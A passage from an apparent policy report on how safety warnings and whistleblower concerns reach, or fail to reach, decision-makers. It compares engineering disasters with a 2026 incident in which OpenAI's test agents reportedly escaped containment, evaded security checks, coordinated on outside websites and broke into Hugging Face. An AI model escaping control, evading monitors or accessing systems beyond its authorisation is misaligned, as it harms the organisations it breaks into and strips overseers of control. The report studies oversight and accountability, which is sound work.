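The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised a different difficulty, because an internal research model carried out most of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one. The break-in looks like the kind of cybersecurity breach the European rules address, and if a model on sale in Europe had carried it out, the company would have had five days to report it.

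SB 53 reaches further because its reporting duty covers incidents involving any of a developer's frontier models, whether or not the public can use them. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is delegated oversight again, since the company writes both the assessment and the summary. The office could check either one only if it knew what to ask for.

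It is uncertain whether the attack itself counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. It injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it caused damage near the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so it could qualify only under the clause on deception. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which supports the view that they escaped OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents had not made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law also exempts behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception, although OpenAI had designed these tests to measure hacking.

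If the clause did apply, the deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI recognised on 20 July what its agents had done. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so the duty would not have produced an earlier warning. A lower threshold, such as any unauthorised internet access by an agent, would have started the reporting period in May, but the Office of Emergency Services would then have to read many reports about trivial escapes.

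### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he states that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The rest of the complaint consists of allegations that no court has tested:

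- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and the attack was foreseeable.
- It misled customers and the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies.
- Its agents also gained unauthorised access to other outside systems, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to subpoenas it sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

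*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the reply OpenAI gave to CNBC. The company said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack by publishing a technical report and a separate independent one, notifying the organisations affected and strengthening its safeguards. It complained that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

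The reply has some force. OpenAI has published more about this attack than companies usually do about their security failures, and a developer that volunteered nothing would have given Bonta less to quote. A company that faces dozens of lawsuits also has ordinary legal reasons to hand over no more than it must. But the published reports are mainly about one attack, only part of which the independent investigators could examine, so they are not enough to answer a question about 80 other occasions.

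The number is hard to interpret because "lost control" could describe an agent that opened a web page it should not have, or one that took over a server. Eighty cases of the first kind would be a nuisance, but even a few of the second would mean that the Hugging Face attack was not an exception. To classify each case, Bonta's staff need to know the date, the model, what the agent reached and who noticed. Bonta says OpenAI refuses to provide roughly this information. His office also needs people who can interpret the answers. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* quotes Bonta as saying that his office is "beefing up" its expertise.

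Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not for a failure to report under SB 53. He wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 for 80 of them. Judges can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers a company misled, which could make the total far higher.

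The suit may get him the details, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce its records, but that will take time. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX until Boeing answered its questions, and the Department of Motor Vehicles took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits. OpenAI needs no permit from California to test a model, so it can keep testing while the two sides argue about what it has to hand over.

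## Legislators, resignations and open letters

California's attorney general could sue OpenAI only under laws that already existed. Legislators can write new ones, and they can question a company in public even if it has broken no rule. They have four main ways to act on an employee's concern:

| Step | What it can force | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the company | Nothing | Senator Richard Blumenthal gave OpenAI 15 days to answer in September 2026 |
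| Hold a hearing | Public answers, but only from witnesses who agree to come | Senators held one 71 days after OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face |
| Issue a subpoena | Documents or testimony | Days if a committee agrees, but months or years if the company fights it in court |
| Pass a law | New duties for every company the law covers | The aviation reform law came 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash |

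None of these steps normally stops a particular test or release. A lone senator cannot give a company orders, and a committee can demand documents but cannot control products. A legislature can ban a practice, but it relies on agencies and courts to enforce the ban. This process is slow compared with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out within about three days.

The companies themselves ordered the pauses that followed. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also got into outside systems, both paused some evaluations to add safeguards. A legislature could give an agency the power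 to order such a pause, but would have to do so before an emergency.

### Insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on what people inside AI companies had seen. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the four witnesses included William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, and Helen Toner, who had left OpenAI's board after it removed and reinstated Altman.

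In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) wrote that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the team responsible for controlling future systems no longer existed, and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote more generally that the launch date determined how much safety work staff could do in some companies, and that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

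Saunders and Toner both wanted independent testing or audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. Saunders also asked for a clear point of contact for insiders. Toner wanted developers to be required to disclose their safety tests, their internal use of models and any real-world incidents.

Eight months later, six senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would grant one of these requests. It is unclear how much the hearing contributed, since OpenAI's exit agreements had already caused a scandal. The bill was still not law by mid-October 2026. California had meanwhile enacted SB 53, which contains weaker versions of several of the requests.

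Saunders's claim about security agreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors, but the senators would have needed the company's access records to verify it. Congress has not rejected what the two witnesses asked for, so their requests should not be classed as overruled. A legislature can leave a request undecided for years without giving a reason, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing opinions requires a decision and an explanation.

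### Blumenthal's letter of 9 September 2026

Two years after the hearing, Republicans chaired the Senate's committees. Blumenthal, a Democrat, could still write to a company but could not issue a subpoena on his own. In the letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), he asked Altman to do seven things by 24 September:

1. Describe every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.
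2. List the websites the agents had used to coordinate, and explain how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 of their posts.
3. Disclose whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood Research could see, and why it had given them data for only a limited period.
4. Explain how it had assessed whether technical changes in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, would make the model harder to oversee.
5. Explain why it had released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor.
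6. State when it had learned that agents were using outside websites, and why it had not disclosed this.
7. State when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations.

Blumenthal could be this precise because he drew on what others had already published. Outside researchers had found the agents' posts on an abandoned German website and suggested that OpenAI knew of them by June. The letter's first question was based on an unnamed OpenAI employee's statement to Time that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". The letter cites a public post by Tomek Korbak on Astra's reduced monitorability. Korbak was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed later that month. His account of his dismissal concerns his contact with METR, not this post.

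A public reply from OpenAI is hard to find, though the company may have answered privately. California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026, filed almost eight weeks after Blumenthal's deadline, cites more than 80 losses of control, which partly answers the first question. But even the state's attorney general, who could issue subpoenas, complained that OpenAI had withheld the details.

Other legislators had no easier time. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic in August and called for hearings. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a homeland security subcommittee, wrote to Altman on the same day as Blumenthal and opened an inquiry. Hawley held a hearing on 30 September and said Altman had declined an invitation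 to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Altman had been willing to meet senators in July, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026), but such meetings normally leave no public record.

In Altman's absence, outside evaluators supplied most of the detail. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation and that roughly 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo also testified, but he had left OpenAI in 2024 and could not describe the July events as an insider. Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, but their knowledge of the company becomes outdated.

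The senators then disagreed about what to do. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a pause because "we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Democrat, had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Better evidence about OpenAI's agents would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how China would behave.

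### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". Huamani reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

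He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving that up made his sincerity harder to question, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. His warning was therefore a forecast from someone who knew the technology well.

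Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to testify. On 5 October, 27 days after he resigned, he told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. The Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared and stressed their commitment to safety.

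Menin asked each company to put a number on the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none was acceptable. Menin called the response "flippant at best". But Dwyer had also offered a standard the council could check, saying that companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. The council could ask OpenAI for the written case for its newest model and the one it had made before the July tests, which would be more informative than a percentage.

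The council was considering bills to make companies disclose information about AI tools, require outside approval of AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. That share could make up for a whistleblower's lost equity, but only if the company had broken a law, which Coxon did not allege. The city also has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains a model. Much of his warning therefore concerned things the council could not change, although it could restrict what the city buys.

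The New York City Council's power to demand evidence was largely untested. City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported in August that Menin had issued no subpoenas in her first eight months as speaker. By the time of its hearing on AI risks, the council had subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company had responded but was unlikely to send anyone.

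Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence. An employee in California should see a lawyer before accepting, because the bodies that SB 53 lists for reporting a danger do not include a city council in another state.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of competing companies jointly asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is a single sentence, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison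 (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

If Anthropic's staff persuaded their company to slow down, OpenAI could take the lead, and the reverse is also true. Staff at either company can therefore more easily support a limit on both companies than one on their own, which makes a joint letter suitable. Signing was also fairly safe, since it would be awkward for a company to punish an engineer for signing a letter that its chief executive had also signed.

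But the letter won such broad agreement by leaving out specifics. It did not call for an immediate slowdown, and it named no model, deadline or sign of danger that should trigger one. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is a concern by this report's definition, but hardly dissent, because it did not contradict any decision the companies had made.

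The government they had appealed to showed little enthusiasm for the idea. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and the accord he signed in late September largely left the companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press. Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. As head of Anthropic, he could also order a delay himself, and he announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and it is unclear whether the staff letter influenced it.

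### Should worried staff leave?

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice such employees face in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because managers have a reason to listen to people they might lose. But exit can also weaken voice if the people who care most are the first to go. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, which had little reason to improve after their most demanding customers switched to lorries.

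On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for that view. A capable researcher speeds up the company's work whatever her opinion of it, and a respected safety team makes the company's promises more believable. Staying can also weaken her criticism. Hirschman noted that officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the US government became licensed dissenters, whose objections colleagues expected and therefore discounted. The three dismissals at OpenAI suggest that even people hired to work on safety cannot count on keeping their jobs. An employee who leaves can speak to legislators without asking her manager, and if enough scarce specialists left together, they might slow the company down.

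One argument for staying is that nobody outside OpenAI could have seen its agents reach the internet in May. If the employees most likely to be alarmed by such an event leave, their replacements may be less worried or less able to recognise it. Insiders can fix a monitor the same day, without having to persuade a legislature as former employees do. Employees can also speak publicly without resigning. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Anthropic's alignment lead echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution.

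Whether it is better to resign or stay probably depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so by staying he would have contributed to the race he objected to. Someone who reads the alerts from agents' tests contributes less to that race and is harder to replace as a witness. She has more reason to stay, at least until managers stop her from doing the work.

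Staff can also threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 to get Altman reinstated. Many of them had shares to protect. A threat to resign over safety would put that money at risk, so fewer would join. It would still be more forceful than a general letter if it named a condition, such as a test that the company must pass before release.

### How much to reveal

Anyone who speaks publicly has to decide how much confidential detail to include. Leaving it out reduces the risk of a lawsuit or dismissal and avoids helping attackers, but it gives outsiders less to check or act on.

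| Statement | Detail it contained | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders's testimony | The kind of security flaw and roughly how many people could have exploited it | Who had access to the models, and when OpenAI tightened it |
| The unnamed employee's remark to Time | That similar incidents had already happened | How many there were, and when |
| Coxon's posts and testimony | No particular incident | Whether his colleagues shared his fears |
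| Pacing the Frontier | None | Who had signed |

The statements with the largest audience or the most signatures gave investigators the least usable information. Coxon said he had seen no compromise of safety at Anthropic, so the lack of detail does not mean that he withheld something useful. General statements can also be enough to support a general request, and Toner could argue that developers should have to disclose their tests without publishing test logs herself. But a legislator who wants a company to delay a particular model needs to know what is wrong with that model.

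Saunders's testimony and the remark to Time show that a little detail can be very useful. Saunders described the flaw without explaining how to exploit it. The unnamed employee disclosed less than a sentence of information, and a senator used it to request a complete list of incidents.

Ruth, the invented tester, could likewise tell a committee's staff which test to ask about, when it was run and which version of the model it tested, instead of publishing the logs of her 200 runs. The committee could then request the records from her company, or subpoena them if enough members agreed. She would still need legal advice, because her contract might treat the existence of the test as confidential, and the company might guess who had mentioned the test.

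## The cases compared

In the table, the last receiver is the last person or body known to have received the concern before the harm occurred or the matter became public. The final column gives the number of days from the first written or recorded warning to the harm (H) or the disclosure (D). This number is approximate where only the month or year is known.

| Case | Who knew | First receiver | Last receiver | Outcome | Days |
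|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 1969–72 | Three engineers | Their managers | Board of directors | Overruled | About 1,265 (H) |
| DC-10, 1972–74 | Dan Applegate | His superior at Convair | Convair's senior managers | Not forwarded | 614 (H) |
| Challenger, 1985–86 | Thiokol's engineers | Thiokol's managers | Two NASA managers at Marshall | Overruled, then downgraded | 190 (H) |
| Tepco, 2000–02 | Kei Sugaoka | Japan's nuclear regulator | The same | Unusable at first | About 730 (D) |
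| Columbia, 2003 | Debris Assessment Team | An engineering manager | Mission Management Team | Downgraded; strongest warning unsent | 11 (H) |
| 737 MAX, 2012–18 | A test pilot, later an employee acting for the FAA | Colleagues at Boeing | Colleagues at Boeing | Downgraded, then not forwarded | More than 2,000 (H) |
| Titan, 2018–23 | David Lochridge | Stockton Rush | OSHA | Overruled, then unusable | 1,976 (H) |
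| Hamaoka, 2025–26 | An unnamed informant | Japan's nuclear regulator | The same | None: the regulator acted | About 325 (D) |
| Uber, 2018 | Robbie Miller | Executives | The same | Overruled (closest label) | 5 (H) |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI staff | Microsoft | Microsoft | Overruled, if press reports are right | Not known |
| Security memo, OpenAI | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Colleagues and leaders | Directors | None: by his account, directors acted | Not known |
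| Cruise, 2023 | More than 100 employees | Colleagues | Staff who met regulators | Unsent | 11 (D) |
| Copilot Designer, 2023 | Shane Jones | His managers | OpenAI | Downgraded, later overruled | 13 (D) |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2025–26 | About a dozen OpenAI employees | Colleagues | OpenAI's managers | Probably overruled | About 240 (H) |
| Security emails, OpenAI, 2026 | Two employees | Top executives | The same | Overruled, if the press report is right | Some months (H) |
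| Hugging Face, 2026 | An OpenAI team, then on-call staff | Nobody, in May | Incident responders | Unsent, then downgraded | About 46 (H) |

The table leaves out disputes that did not concern one identifiable hazard, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation and the removal of Sam Altman. The BART engineers had not predicted the fault that caused the Fremont accident, so their figure does not measure how early they foresaw it.

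### Patterns in both groups

In 12 of the 16 cases, somebody in the sender's organisation could have stopped the work, delayed it or alerted the people in danger. Most of these concerns could therefore have succeeded without reaching a regulator or a legislature, if somebody a few levels above the sender had made a different decision. The DC-10 is the clearest exception, because Convair could not change another company's aircraft.

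Deadlines made that decision harder in both groups. NASA's managers had a deadline for the space station, and OpenAI's executives reportedly told two employees that tests had to keep pace with model releases. The drawbacks of a delay are easier to see than any accident it prevents.

Decision-makers in both groups also wanted evidence of danger from people who could only show that safety was in doubt. The Columbia and Thiokol engineers faced this demand. OpenAI's old threshold for calling the police had a similar effect, though it was easier to justify.

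Some FAA staff knew that Boeing had strengthened MCAS, and some OpenAI staff knew that agents had got online, but in both cases the colleagues who had to make decisions did not know.

Five of the eight engineering intervals lasted more than 600 days, while the longest AI interval of known length is about eight months. Companies have run capable AI agents for only a short time, so the table cannot yet include a warning from 2025 that precedes an accident in 2030. The difference therefore does not establish that AI hazards cause harm sooner. Still, the table shows that some AI warnings leave only days or weeks to act, as Columbia's did.

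### Three real differences

Engineers can often point to an agreed limit. OceanGate, for example, planned to take the Titan far deeper than the manufacturer of its viewport had certified. Ruth has no comparable figure for how often an agent may ignore an order to stop. California's legal threshold for a catastrophic risk helps determine which reports the law protects, but it does not define when a model is too dangerous to release.

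Outsiders who want a developer to wait have the same difficulty. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October to maintain OpenAI's model pause until independent oversight existed. They specified that someone independent must check the models, but not what result would be acceptable.

This contrast is a matter of degree. Thiokol had no launch rule for cold joints, and a clear limit did not stop Rush. But a limit makes it easier to recognise that someone has overruled a safety concern, which may be why Lochridge's complaint is so much easier to judge today than Jones's.

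AI models also change quickly. The shuttle's booster joint had the same design in January 1986 as it did six months earlier, when Roger Boisjoly wrote about it. A developer may retrain or replace a model within weeks, so a manager can tell Ruth that her six runs came from an old version. If the new version doesn't have the fault, her warning no longer applies, but the manager can't know that unless someone has repeated the test. A review that takes six months, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's once could, might end with a verdict on a model that the company no longer uses.

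Many of the most serious AI warnings are about something that has never happened. Nobody can check Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk of losing control of AI against past catastrophes. The engineers who warned about the DC-10 and the space shuttle had smaller failures to study. A DC-10 had lost its cargo door over Ontario almost two years before the Paris crash, and hot gas had leaked past the shuttle's O-rings on earlier flights.

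That difference applies to warnings of catastrophe, not to AI in general. People died in Tempe and Tumbler Ridge. The agents' unauthorised internet access in May 2026 was also the kind of minor failure that engineers use to predict worse ones.

### Who goes outside, and when

Sixteen well-known cases are a poor guide to what happens to a typical concern. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases chosen more systematically, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews and press reports to answer questions about the whistleblower, the organisation and what happened.

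Half of the 30 people made their first report to somebody outside the organisation, and at least 83 percent made their last report outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because in some cases the sources were unclear. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample contains only successful reports and favours famous ones. It is also so small that, even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true share who start outside could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 69 percent. Lochridge is one of the 30, so the study and the table above are not entirely independent evidence.

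Larger studies find that people nearly always report misconduct inside their company first. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) reports on a 2011 survey of American private-sector employees. Of those who had reported misconduct, 3 percent went outside the company first and 18 percent went outside at some point, most of them after trying inside.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 people who had raised a concern and rung a British advice line. They had made 1,516 attempts to raise their concerns, 80.7 percent of them internally. The callers were probably less successful than most people who report a problem, since someone whose manager has fixed the problem has little reason to ring. The researchers also cite an Australian study of public servants, in which 97 percent of cases began internally.

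If the American survey is right about people who report misconduct in general, a case that began outside the organization was about 32 times as likely to be on Beri and Baker's lists as one that began inside. Part of the gap may be because the listed cases were more serious. The survey also covered minor misconduct, and 82 percent of respondents said they would go outside over a big enough crime. But much of the gap is probably because whistleblowers become well known by going outside. Anyone who designs a reporting system around famous cases will therefore focus too much on agencies and journalists and too little on line managers.

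The figures for retaliation are closer together. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) reports a survey of 17,778 people in 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 42 percent felt that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. Managers and compliance staff, asked about cases they knew of, put the figure at 34 percent. In a global survey by ECI (2023), a business-ethics organisation, 46 percent of employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. "Treated badly" covers much more than dismissal, and people can be wrong about why a manager was unpleasant to them, but retaliation is clearly not confined to famous cases.

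Respondents in Brown's survey left about 30 percent of the wrongdoing they observed unreported, and the figure in the American survey was 35 percent. Only three of the table's 16 rows contain "unsent". Investigators can rarely find a concern that nobody wrote down, so the true share of unsent AI concerns could be much higher than the table suggests. But none of these surveys is about AI, and few of the reports they cover concern public safety. In the Australasian survey, dangers to public health, safety or the environment featured in 2.7 percent of the cases that one group of respondents described and 5.5 percent of the other group's.

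### Illustration: five relays

The numbers in this example are invented. Ruth's warning has to pass through five people to reach the chief executive, and each has a 0.8 probability of passing it on intact. The chance that it arrives is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. About two in three warnings would get lost even though each person is fairly reliable. For 90 percent of warnings to arrive, each person would have to pass on about 98 percent.

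Ruth could also send the warning through a second route, such as the staff of the board's safety committee. If that route also has five relays and the two are independent, each fails 67 percent of the time and both fail 45 percent, so at least one copy arrives 55 percent of the time. Shortening the original route to three relays would work almost as well, delivering the warning 51 percent of the time.

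Real routes often lead to the same people, so they are not independent. For this reason, Rodney Rocha declined a colleague's offer to seek pictures of Columbia's wing through her own channels. If Ruth's two routes share their last two relays, the chance of delivery falls from 55 to 49 percent.

Shared causes can weaken a second route more than shared people do. An approaching release date puts pressure on every manager at once, and a concern that Ruth cannot quantify will be hard to defend on either route. If the two routes always failed together, the second would add nothing and the chance would stay at 33 percent. Confidential channels are also less separate than they look. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that most people who used a specialist channel, such as a hotline or the audit department, had already told somebody else, usually a manager. That person could then guess who had made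 the report.

Persistence may still help. Among the callers Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied, the share who believed they had prompted a serious investigation rose from 16.1 percent on the first attempt to 24.7 percent on the second. The people who tried again may have had better evidence, which could explain part of the increase.

### Illustration: screening a thousand concerns

Besides carrying messages, those five people decide which ones deserve the next person's time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's staff raise 1,000 concerns, of which 20 are grave. A screener flags 80 percent of the grave concerns and 10 percent of the rest. The next person then receives 16 grave concerns and 98 others, so only 14 percent of the flagged concerns are grave.

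This is the managers' case for filtering. Without a screener, an executive would have to read 1,000 concerns to find 20. Even with one, if the executive halted a test for every flagged concern, about six in seven halts would be needless. Some real organizations receive far more reports. According to Beri and Baker, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips and similar reports in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Awards depend on penalties, so they undercount the useful tips, but staff still had to sort those tips from the rest.

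More screening makes the executive's list more accurate. In this table, each further screener works independently and has the same accuracy:

| Number of screeners | Grave concerns left, of 20 | Other concerns left, of 980 | Share that are grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Two | About 13 | About 10 | 57% |
| Three | About 10 | About 1 | 91% |

Each of the three screeners can truthfully claim to have passed on 80 percent of the grave concerns they saw, but together they lost about half. The executive may still think the system works very well, because nine in ten of the concerns that reach him are grave and he can't tell from those that others were lost.

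Rechecking a sample of the rejected concerns would help, but it would often miss the grave ones. One screener rejects 886 concerns, four of them grave. A reviewer who reread 100 of the 886 at random would have a 62 percent chance of finding none of the four. Starting with the concerns whose senders predicted the worst harm would work better, but the reviewer could easily miss one written as mildly as Rocha's of 21 January.

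### Warnings that no accident followed

Investigators start with a disaster and look back for warnings. They usually find some, because large projects produce many. They learn how often a warning came before a disaster, but a manager needs to know how often a disaster follows a warning. Suppose that 90 percent of large projects have a written safety warning on file, whether or not they fail. Investigators would then find a warning in 90 percent of disasters, even though projects with warnings were no more likely to fail than projects without them.

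Selection bias affects every row of the table. A warning followed by an accident gets an inquiry, but warnings that managers rightly dismissed and warnings that worked are usually forgotten. For example, Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring within a day of METR's finding it, and no legislature will hold a hearing about that. AI cases are filtered further because, as Nolan argues, the companies alone decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents.

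Better records of ordinary incidents would help correct the bias. Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) describes a bill he and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 that would have the Department of Energy collect data on the likelihood of AI incidents such as losses of control. The department would also need to count the warnings that came to nothing to correct the bias fully.

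Hindsight bias also distorts how people read the cases they do study. A reader who knows that Columbia's wing had a hole in it sees Rocha's email as the one message that mattered that week. Linda Ham did not know how the flight would end, and she also had reassurance from a tile specialist whom managers trusted. A fairer test would give experienced engineers the files on Columbia and several flights that landed safely, leave out how each flight ended, and ask which flights needed pictures.

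The patterns in the table may still be real. If they are, they should also appear in a set of decisions that wasn't chosen for bad results, such as every model release by one developer in a year.

| Pattern in the failed cases | Prediction for an ordinary case |
|---|---|
| Concerns lose force as people summarise them | The decision-maker's version has fewer caveats than the sender's, even when the release goes well |
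| Deadlines count against delay | Managers reject equally serious concerns more often as the release date approaches |
| The sender has to prove danger | Minutes record more demands for evidence from people who want to wait than from people who want to proceed |
| Separate groups hold parts of the evidence | Interviews with two teams reveal relevant facts that neither has told the other |
| Outsiders hear late | If no harm occurs, partner companies and regulators usually never hear of the concern |
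| People who report suffer for it | They leave or lose promotions more often than similar colleagues, even when managers accepted the concern |

If summaries lost just as many caveats before successful releases as before failed ones, the loss would be a normal feature of large organisations and could not by itself explain why one release ended badly. It might still be worth preventing, since a company cannot know beforehand which caveat will matter. If the loss were much rarer before successful releases, it would be a more plausible cause of the failures.

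Only the prediction about retaliation has much evidence from ordinary workplaces, and that evidence is mostly employees' own accounts. To test the other predictions, a researcher would need a developer's issue tracker, meeting minutes and drafts, including those for releases that went well.
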